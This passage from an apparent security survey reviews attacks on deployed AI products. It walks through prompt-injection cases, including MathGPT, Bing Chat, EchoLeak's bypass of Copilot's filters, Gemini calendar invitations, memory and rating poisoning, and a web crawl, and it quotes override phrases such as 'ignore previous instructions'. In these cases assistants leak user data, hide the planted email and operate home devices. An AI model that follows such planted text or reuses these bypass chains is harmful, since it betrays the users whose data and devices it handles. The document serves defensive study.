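| Proofpoint filter | Scores in email headers | "Many" emails | Better scores for malicious emails, no rate given | Disputed the impact and advised changes to settings |
| Kaspersky network | How to compute features, and labels from scans | Scans of a large file collection | Similar to the 89% white-box rate | Ran the test itself and tried defences |
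| Android apps | The whole model | None | 54 of 116 apps altered | Developers informed, responses not reported |
| MITRE's face identification exercise | Which people the model could identify | Not reported | Chosen misidentification, no rate given | Not reported |
| Commercial face recognition camera | Nothing needed to design the patch | None for the design | 48–56% failed recognition | Manufacturer informed, response not reported |
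| Amazon Rekognition | Confidence scores | 100 per person | 92.8% impersonation at a threshold of 99 | Not reported |

The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on what leaks about the model, from none with a copy of it to a hundred or more with only its scores. The commercial camera is a partial exception, because the researchers could design patches on open models without learning anything from the camera. This lowered their success rate, even though they were only trying to prevent recognition.

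MITRE ATLAS classifies the Proofpoint, Kaspersky, face identification and Android cases as exercises rather than incidents. In an exercise, a team picks a target and works on it until an attack succeeds, and failed attempts are less likely to appear in a public catalogue. The number of successful exercises therefore can't show how often criminals try these attacks or how many products would resist them.

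Even an exact success rate doesn't show how much fraud to expect, because that also depends on how common attacks are. If one in a million face checks were an impersonation attempt with a 92.8% chance of success, the rate found in the Rekognition test, slightly less than one check in a million would end in fraud. If one in a thousand were such an attempt, the figure would be almost one in a thousand. A bank can't learn from the test how common such attempts are among its own checks.

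The Android study comes closest to measuring how common a weakness is, because it started with a large collection of apps. The 54 altered apps were about 0.1% of those searched, or 47% of those in which the researchers found a model. The researchers targeted popular apps and apps related to AI, so neither percentage applies to Android apps in general. They also made all the altered copies themselves and didn't look for any in circulation.

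## Tests on deployed assistants built on language models

An assistant built on a language model returns text, whereas an email filter or a face check returns a verdict. The product around the assistant may turn that text into a web request, a calendar entry or a running program. An outsider can influence the text by typing to the assistant as a user, by planting content that it will read on another user's behalf, or by changing what it remembers or what it learns from feedback.

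### A maths site that ran its model's code

MITRE ATLAS documents the case of MathGPT, a website that answered maths problems users typed in words. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote a Python program to solve each problem, and the site displayed the program alongside the answer. After trying various inputs, one user suspected that the site ran whatever code GPT-3 produced. The user told the model to ignore its instructions and print a harmless greeting instead, and the greeting appeared.

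The user then asked for code to list the server's environment variables, settings that a running program can read. One of them was the operator's key for GPT-3, and anyone with it could have run up charges on the operator's account. Another request produced a program with an endless loop, and the site stopped responding until the server restarted.

The user influenced what GPT-3 wrote without breaking into the server, and the site then ran GPT-3's output as code on its own machine. In a chatbot that couldn't run code, the same requests would have produced only a few harmless lines of text. The operator could therefore have limited the damage without making GPT-3 harder to manipulate, for instance by running the code in an isolated process that had no access to the key and stopped after a few seconds.

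### Hidden text on web pages

In the MathGPT attack, the attacker was also the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) argued that when an assistant retrieves outside material, attackers can also affect other people's sessions remotely, through indirect prompt injection. The researchers demonstrated this on applications they had built and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

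Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser if the user allowed it. In one demonstration, the page contained instructions in size-zero text, which the chatbot could process but a person couldn't see. Bing Chat began to talk like a pirate, tried to get the user's name, and offered a link with the name encoded in its address, so clicking it would have sent the name to the attacker.

A similar attack on ChatGPT, also in MITRE ATLAS, didn't require the user to click anything. Instructions planted in a web page made ChatGPT include an image from the attacker's server in its answer, with the user's conversation in the image's address. ChatGPT's interface automatically requested the image to display it, which sent the conversation to the attacker. The planted instructions could also make ChatGPT call a travel plugin that the user hadn't asked for.

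In 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and documents. They planted an entry in the material that Copilot searches. When Copilot retrieved the entry in response to an employee's question, it changed how Copilot used its search tool, so that the answer could contain fraudulent bank details. The employee still had to transfer the money, and a phone call to the supposed recipient could have prevented the loss.

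### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak an organisation's data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack using Aim's disclosure. The attacker needed no account at the organisation. The email sat in an employee's mailbox until Copilot retrieved it to answer a question from the employee. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put sensitive details from the employee's files into a web address in its answer.

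Microsoft had several defences along this path. A classifier screened incoming content for instructions aimed at Copilot, but the email was worded as a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed an alternative way of writing them. The employee would have had to click a link, so the researchers used an image instead, as in the ChatGPT attack. The browser's security policy blocked images from unapproved sites, but a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch any address passed to it, so the researchers used that service to send the data out. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

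Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 that required no action from customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips such links and images from incoming outside content, and organisations can reportedly restrict its use of outside messages in some contexts. Removing the links and images keeps data from leaving through them, but it doesn't stop the model from following instructions in an email.

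Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, so it is a test on a real product rather than an incident. Judgements of its severity also differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US vulnerability database 7.5.

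The same paper describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the feature to find sensitive messages, put them in a web address and visit that address. OpenAI's servers made the request, so it might not appear in any log on the user's computer or company network. The researchers reported success in all their controlled tests.

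### Calendar invitations and a smart home

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, made Google's Gemini assistants operate devices in a home by putting instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. Depending on the recipient's settings, Google Calendar can add an invitation before the recipient responds. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

Gemini divides its work between a main model, called the orchestrator, and agents for services such as the calendar and home devices. When the user asked about the week's events, the calendar agent returned their titles, including the planted one, and the orchestrator added them to the conversation. The planted title contained an instruction to wait until the user said something like "thanks". The orchestrator then called the home agent, which opened a window, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights.

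Google had tried to keep the agents apart by letting only the orchestrator call them and by keeping each agent's working material private. But the orchestrator received every agent's output, so text from the calendar reached the one component that could use all the tools. On Android phones, Gemini could also open other apps. In one demonstration it joined a Zoom meeting and streamed video of the user, and in another it opened a web page that could reveal the user's location.

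The researchers rated most of these attacks "very likely". The score is the average of six ratings from 0 to 3, where a higher number means an easier attack: equipment (3), expertise (2), opportunity (3), knowledge of the target (2), preparation time (3) and user involvement (2). The average is 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as very likely. The score shows how easy an attack is to attempt, but none of the six ratings measures how often Gemini follows the planted text.

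Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect injected instructions. A confirmation request can stop the window from opening even after the planted text has misled the model, if the user reads the request before agreeing. In a statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of the attacks working.

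### What an assistant remembers

The invitation's planted title affects only the conversation that retrieves it. But the invitation stays in the calendar, so the attack can recur whenever the user asks about upcoming events. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) calls this retrieval-dependent persistence and notes that activation isn't guaranteed.

An attacker can make the change last longer by getting the assistant to save it. Gemini keeps a list of facts about each user, called Saved Info, for use in later conversations. Planted text can add an entry to this list, such as an instruction to always recommend a particular investment. Nassi and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration of such an attack on Gemini's web application. Deleting the original email or invitation wouldn't remove the entry, because it is stored separately.

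Stored content can also spread from one assistant to another. In an exercise described by MITRE ATLAS, an email assistant saved incoming messages and consulted them when drafting replies. Researchers sent it a message containing instructions to copy that message and personal data into its replies. Another assistant that stored one of these replies could then follow the same instructions.

| What the attacker changes | Who is affected | How to undo it |
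|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Its user, until the conversation ends | Start a new conversation |
| An email, invitation or document | Anyone whose assistant retrieves it | Delete the item |
| An entry in saved memory | One user, in later conversations | Delete the entry |
| The model's weights | Everyone who uses the model | Retrain it or restore an earlier version |

Only the last of these changes the model itself. If a company trains on its users' ratings, an attacker may be able to cause this change without access to the company's training system.

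### Ratings that change the weights

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, and some companies use these ratings to retrain their models. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way for one user to teach a model false facts using only prompts and ratings, even though users can't write the model's answers.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to treat an invented animal, the wag, as real. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply either that the wag lives in the African jungle or that no such animal is known, then gives the false reply a thumbs up and the true one a thumbs down. The coin flip gets the model to give each reply some of the time. This matters because the attacker can't reward a false reply the model never gives, and rewarding one it always gives would teach it little. GPT-5 gave the reply the attacker wanted in 43% of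 trials with prompts like this, but the researchers didn't retrain it.

The researchers retrained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them the attacker's. On two-choice questions about invented things, the model chose the false answer 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had also added the real question to each coin-flip prompt. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that checked only such scores would probably miss the attack.

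The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total. With false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings don't cancel out the malicious ones because they push the model in unrelated directions, while the malicious ratings all push it in one direction.

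The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For invented things and financial news, the model went back to its original answers even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were malicious. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to induce. With 200 malicious ratings, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its programs. It already wrote some code without the check, so the attack only had to make this more common.

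The result also depended on the training method. With a second method, DPO, the false answer appeared in 11% of two-choice questions and 5% of open ones. The paper describes these effects as comparable to those of the main method, but they seem far smaller.

Hillel and colleagues simulated the ratings and didn't attack a live product. A company could limit how many ratings it uses from each account, or notice one user asking for hundreds of coin flips. Users have corrupted a public chatbot, Microsoft's Tay, through what it learned from them, but Tay learned from conversations rather than ratings.

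### Success rates for current agents

The demonstrations on Copilot and Gemini show that an attack can work, but not how often. Public competitions and developers' own tests now provide success rates for attacks on agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks such as writing code or using a browser. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, and the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

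Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, turned 1,804 of the attacks into a benchmark, choosing ones that had transferred well between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that an attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against the model in one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. Within 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

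These rates depend on both the model and the attacks in the benchmark. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. In the September system card, the same model's rate was 4.8%. By then, Gray Swan had updated the benchmark and Anthropic had added 670 attacks to its report.

A fixed set of attacks also leaves out adaptive ones. For coding and computer use, Anthropic therefore used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios. For browser use, it tested newer Claude models with attacks developed against an older one. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1. The safeguards in the browser test included a classifier that blocks risky actions, while the only safeguard in the other tests was a check for injected instructions in what the agent reads.

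| Test | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Success with safeguards | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 31 | 2.05% | 18 |
| Coding, newer Shade attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 38 | 12.80% | 36 |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 2 | 0.07% | 2 |
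| Browser use | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 10 | 0% | 0 |

No attack succeeded in the 110 browser scenarios, which is encouraging, but if the attack could work in 2.7% of all such scenarios, a test of this size would still record no successes about one time in twenty. The measured rate also depends on which attempts are counted. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered, and Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards followed 1.4% of them. Including runs in which the model never opened the planted page would have lowered the rate without making the model any safer.

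Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or outperformed Opus 5 in every prompt injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when the attack was typed into the chat and higher ones when it came through tools or outside content.

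Outside researchers continue to find attacks on finished products. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, July 2026) reports that a request to summarise a code repository sometimes led the agent to run untrusted code, though in ten runs the agent refused twice and safety classifiers were triggered in four. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan is running a three-week public contest with prizes for attacks on production agents.

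### A safeguard that changed the model

Fable 5.1's poor results in the coding tests came mostly from another model. The product has classifiers that detect dangerous requests about cybersecurity or biology. If a request triggers one, the product can pass it to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. With the older Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. With the newer attacker it handled about 64%, and all the successful attacks came from requests it handled.

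None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in the newer test led to a successful attack. The classifier may have diverted the most effective attacks, so this result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others. Someone who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to prompt injection could get an older model's resistance instead, because of a safeguard designed for a different danger. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, the switch to the older model made no noticeable difference.

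### From one attempt to many

The formula for faking a road sign applies here too. With k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. If it works 0.1% of the time, the chance reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts. A planted email costs almost nothing to send, so a low success rate per attempt may give little protection against a persistent attacker.

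Real attempts aren't independent, though, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the formula, the success rate should have reached 86% after ten attempts, but it was only 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those two rates equal 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use test. This suggests that every attempt failed in a few scenarios.

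A better estimate gives each scenario s its own probability p_s and averages over all of them:

average of 1 − (1 − p_s)^k

Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate per attempt is 1%. If every scenario had that rate, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts on the same scenario would be about 87%. Here, it is about 49% for a scenario chosen at random, and further attempts can't raise it above 50%. For a user whose task is in the vulnerable half, the chance is about 98%.

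An attacker with an account on the same product can also practise on their own mailbox, so the victim's organisation might see only one email. Such practice could reduce two difficulties that Anthropic points out: real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

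## Attacks seen in practice, and surveys of those who defend

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, usually with permission or on their own accounts. Fraudsters, protesters and pranksters have attacked AI products too, mostly with methods that need no mathematics.

### A chatbot that repeated its users

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned from those conversations. MITRE describes how users coordinated to exploit this by repeatedly sending Tay racist and offensive messages. They also used a "repeat after me" command, which made Tay repeat anything they typed. Tay then began to use similar language unprompted with people who had no part in the attack, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

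The attackers needed only Twitter accounts and some coordination. The command alone would have let them embarrass Microsoft one post at a time, but because Tay learned from its conversations, the abuse spread to everyone else's. Tay's users could dictate its answer, while the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' experiments with thumbs-up ratings had to get the model to give a false answer before rewarding it.

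Antivirus companies also learn from files that strangers submit. In another of MITRE's cases, someone generated altered copies of a common ransomware sample and uploaded them to a platform where antivirus companies get samples. Several companies began to classify the copies as that ransomware, although most of the copies wouldn't run. The uploader corrupted the companies' data without breaking into anything, but the known result was false alarms rather than undetected malware.

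### Wigs, forged licences and false video

California's unemployment office used ID.me to check applicants' identities. Applicants uploaded a selfie and a photo of a driving licence, and ID.me's software checked that the licence was authentic and that the two faces matched. According to MITRE, one man collected stolen names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, and obtained fake licences carrying photos of himself in wigs. He filed at least 180 fraudulent claims. The state approved dozens of them and paid him at least $3.4 million.

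The face recognition model correctly matched the selfie to the licence, because both showed the same man. The check failed because it accepted a forged licence, so a more accurate face matcher would still have let him through.

Attackers in a Chinese tax fraud impersonated real people, using personal details and high-resolution face photos bought on an online black market. They used the details to register accounts in the tax system. They also bought cheap customised phones, a virtual camera app and software that turns a photo into a video with effects such as blinking. They used the virtual camera to feed the video to the face recognition service. Once the service accepted it, they used the accounts to send invoices to supposed clients.

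Here too, the face in the video belonged to the person whose identity the attackers claimed, but the service mistook the video for a live person. Software that only adds blinking would probably fail a check that asks for random gestures, but the real-time face swapping that Firc and colleagues tested can follow them. The attackers needed no knowledge of the model and could buy all their equipment.

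### Traffic cones on driverless cars

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could stop a driverless car by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. The group Safe Street Rebel, which opposed the spread of Waymo's and Cruise's robotaxis, encouraged others to do the same.

The protesters had physical access, since they changed what the car's sensors recorded, but it is less clear whether they attacked a model. If the car detected a cone directly in front of it and stopped, its perception was correct and it followed a sensible rule. The protesters would then have exploited the planner's caution, as Wan and colleagues did with ordinary objects beside the road. If the cone blocked a sensor and the software responded to the fault, there may have been no learned model involved. In both cases, the attack succeeded against the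 system as a whole, but there is no evidence that a model made an error.

It therefore seems reasonable to call this an attack on an AI product, but not an adversarial example. MITRE still rates physical environment access as Demonstrated rather than Realized, so it either classifies the protests differently or hasn't recorded them. Other interference with robotaxis is easier to classify. Protesters in Los Angeles set fire to several Waymo cars in June 2025, which destroyed the cars without influencing what any model did.

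### Copying a model through ordinary accounts

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, requires only accounts that can be used to send enough questions. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using the answers to build competing models.

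Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that, in talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is standard, but that doesn't settle whether these companies had permission to use the answers. How much they benefited is also disputed. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

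Distillation is cruder than Carlini and colleagues' theft of a model's last layer, because it yields no parameters. But it is much harder to prevent, because the provider has no single setting to restrict and a question asked for distillation can look like any other customer's. The provider has to notice a pattern across many questions, and perhaps across many accounts.

### Instructions planted on the web

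Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at language models. These were about half of the addresses in an October 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches because many came from tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results from two services that scan the internet for connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

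| Apparent aim | Instructions | Sites | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's work | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in a form |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task for another one |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
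| Steal information | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

Some instructions had more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. Site operators had planted about 78% of the instructions, and the main targets were programs that collect web content. Many of these operators would presumably call this a defence, although it works the same way as an attack. Instructions with more serious aims were rare. They included 157 that were meant to make the model issue commands, such as one to delete a database, and 48 that promoted job candidates to hiring software.

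The count also overstates how many people are doing this. The 12,075 instructions from Common Crawl came from only 285 sites, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the full collection. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an instruction.

About 87% of the instructions were invisible to a person reading the page. Just over half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. Others were in comments in the page's code or in text the same color as the background.

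Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 planted instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, making 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the models received only the page's text, 1.1% with the full HTML code and 0.2% with the server's whole response. For small models reading plain text, it was 8.0%.

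The researchers suggest that the code helps a model recognise hidden text as suspicious. But errors, rather than resistance, explain part of the difference, since 25.8% of trials with the whole response ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model. Reducing a page to plain text should also remove headers and comments. If the sample included instructions in those places, the models never saw them in the plain-text trials, and 3.9% understates how often they followed the instructions they did see. In six trials, the model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

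These tests covered only summaries, so they don't show what a browsing agent with access to someone's accounts would do. The search covered only public pages and known phrases, so it would have missed a private email like the one in EchoLeak, which was worded as a request to its human recipient. It would also have missed a page that shows its instructions only to AI visitors. According to Khodayari and colleagues, Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, and Palo Alto Networks described more heavily disguised cases, but neither company estimated how common such injections are on the web.

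### Simple tactics against classifiers

The planted instructions mostly repeat a few well-known sentences, and there is evidence that people who attack classifiers also prefer simple methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

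*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also reports data from a cybersecurity company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples and passed them to human experts. Most of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a smaller group more closely and published screenshots of 100 such pages. The tricks on these pages had been known for decades. For example, a phishing page can show a company's logo in capitals or in a different font. A person may not notice the change, but a detector may fail to match the logo.

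Apruzzese and colleagues give two main reasons why attackers might not bother with optimisation. The first is that a real product contains much more than a single model. At Facebook, spam had to get past several layers of defence that mixed machine learning with other techniques. The first layers blocked attacks at scale, such as those that rely on many queries, and few events reached the layer where deep learning was most useful. The system combined results from several layers and didn't return its verdict immediately, which would deprive a query attack of most of the information it needs.

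The second reason is cost. In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-place team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last. Someone paying for the attackers' time might have preferred the third-place team, but researchers seldom count time. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and those figures covered only expenses.

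The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. In their slides, the researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such an attack on network intrusion detection, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search.

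### What practitioners have seen

Companies may know of attacks that never reached a public database. Researchers interviewed 15 practitioners for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) and found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine learning systems. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, and 24 of them (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems.

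Only five of the 24 described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of these concerned recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the participants doubted anyone had caused on purpose. Another described job applicants spamming a system to find out what worked, and one was vague. In the last, workers who feared that automation would replace them had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Of the other 19, six described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems such as stolen computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

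On a strict count, about 2% of the participants described a deliberate attack on a model, but the true figure could be higher because nine replies were unclear. Other participants mentioned attacks elsewhere in the survey. One had watched users try out comments to see which ones triggered a spam filter, then share what they learned, which was in effect a query attack done by hand.

The group's 2023 paper, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues), surveyed 271 practitioners on whether outsiders have the access that published attacks require. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and send it inputs, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported that outsiders had the access needed for black-box attacks that alter inputs. The table compares the number of queries that outsiders could send with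 the minimum number needed by 11 published black-box attacks.

| Queries allowed | Practitioners | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | None |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | None |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | Not applicable |
| No answer | 19.1% | Not applicable |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on the least common case, because most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries. This mismatch matters less than it first appears, because an attack that needs 500 queries could also run against at least the 24% of systems that allow more than 1,000. Newer attacks also need fewer queries, with some label-only ones now needing fewer than 100.

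Neither survey provides much evidence about prompt injection. Both recruited people who build or run machine learning systems, and the first predates ChatGPT, while the second excluded anyone who worked only with products like it. The second survey's participants were also mostly from Europe and North America, and they could report only the access they knew about.

### Rare, or unnoticed?

Few optimised attacks are on record. Attackers may seldom use them, because simple methods work and take fewer resources, or they may use them without anyone recognising what happened.

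The surveys give some support to the first explanation. If outsiders can rarely obtain a model or query it freely, they have fewer opportunities for such attacks, which Grosse and colleagues suggest may partly explain the low number of incidents. The frauds against ID.me and the Chinese tax system also fit this explanation, as the attackers made money without needing to design a patch or train a surrogate.

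But a defender could easily mistake an optimised attack for an ordinary error. A sticker that hides a stop sign would cause the same kind of recognition error that the two participants with autonomous vehicles described, and they couldn't tell whether anyone had intended it. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020) and found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks on machine learning. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use.

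The phishing study has a similar blind spot. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at pages the detector was uncertain about. Their sample would include an optimised page that stopped just past the decision boundary, but not one that made the detector confident that the page was safe. The sample is therefore good evidence about attacks that nearly or barely worked, but much weaker evidence about the most effective ones.

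How much the missing records prove depends on how often an attack would leave one. Suppose that n attacks take place and each has a probability q of being noticed, correctly identified and made public. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that no record exists is

(1 − q)^n

If the chance that an attack leaves a record, q, is one in ten, the chance that 50 attacks leave none is about 0.5%. If q is one in a thousand, the chance that 1,000 attacks leave none is about 37%. Nobody has measured q, and it must vary a great deal between kinds of attack. A spam message that gets through leaves almost no evidence, while the victim of a theft wants the money back, although investigators may record the theft as fraud without learning how the software failed.

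I think optimised attacks are probably rare in spam, phishing and identity fraud, though it seems unwise to assume so. The simple methods on record worked well enough that attackers had little reason to develop better ones. That reason weakens as defenders block the simple methods and optimised attacks become easier to produce. There is much less evidence either way for stickers, patches and false sensor signals, because hardly anyone was looking for them.

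### What incident databases leave out

Even attacks that someone notices may be poorly documented in public. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, found only 32 AI security incidents after combining earlier reports with newly collected ones. The published reports had too little detail about the company and its AI system for anyone to properly investigate the attackers' motives. Many incidents stemmed from a failure to follow established security and privacy practices.

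*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compared nine databases, with entry counts from July 2026. The largest, the OECD's, had more than 16,600 entries, and the AI Incident Database had more than 1,500. These totals aren't counts of attacks, because they include many incidents with no attacker, such as unethical uses of AI. Most of the databases also rely on media articles rather than first-hand reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about an abusive chatbot or a self-driving car with a traffic cone on it than about a fraud model that made a few more mistakes than usual.

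Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as an event that affects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and leads to harm, for example to people, property or their rights. This definition would exclude a planted instruction that a model ignored, although a defender would want to know about the attempt. Bieringer and colleagues also propose recording vulnerabilities separately from incidents, since one vulnerability can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities.

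Their scheme has become the basis of a reporting standard at ETSI, a European standards body, and the EU's AI Act requires reports of some serious incidents. Both should lead to more first-hand accounts, but only of attacks the reporting company has noticed.

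## Tests of defences

Some defences work whether or not anyone notices the attack. A LiDAR can reject light that it didn't send, and a robot's controller can block a dangerous movement whatever led the model to command it. Each defence acts at one point between the surroundings and the system's action, and leaves other routes of attack open. For example, a LiDAR that rejects outside light will still accurately measure an object designed to deceive the model.

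### Recognising a LiDAR's own pulses

Random timing keeps an attacker from placing false echoes precisely, but it does little against a flood of rapid pulses. With pulse fingerprinting, the sensor sends pulses in pairs separated by a random gap and accepts only echoes with the same gap, so it can reject much of the flood as well.

A flood can still get through by chance, as Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues explain in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026). If the sensor's gap is 300 nanoseconds, two of the attacker's pulses may arrive about 300 nanoseconds apart. If the attacker sent a pulse every 100 nanoseconds and the sensor tolerated an error of 10 nanoseconds either way, one random gap in five would match a pair of false pulses. A faster flood would match more. An attacker who knows when the sensor scans each direction can succeed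 even more often, as Sato, Suzuki and colleagues showed with their adaptive attack on the Hesai XT32.

The chip that Nonaka and colleagues designed adds a second secret. For each measurement, the sensor also picks a random ratio between the brightness of the two pulses, such as 5:3. It accepts a pair of echoes only if

|measured gap − sent gap| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are the errors it tolerates. Echoes get weaker with distance, but both pulses travel the same path within a fraction of a microsecond, so they weaken equally and the ratio survives. This holds only while the receiver isn't saturated, and a bright enough attack might saturate it.

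In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, 73% of measurements were correct during the flood with the new check, and none were correct without it. Without an attack, all measurements were correct whether or not the check was used. The prototype didn't yet check pulses in real time. The researchers scanned the scene twice with the laser at different strengths, then applied the brightness check to the recorded data. They tested only the flood attack, indoors. An attacker who relayed the sensor's own pulses could reproduce both the gap and the ratio, and the researchers say stopping this would take other defences.

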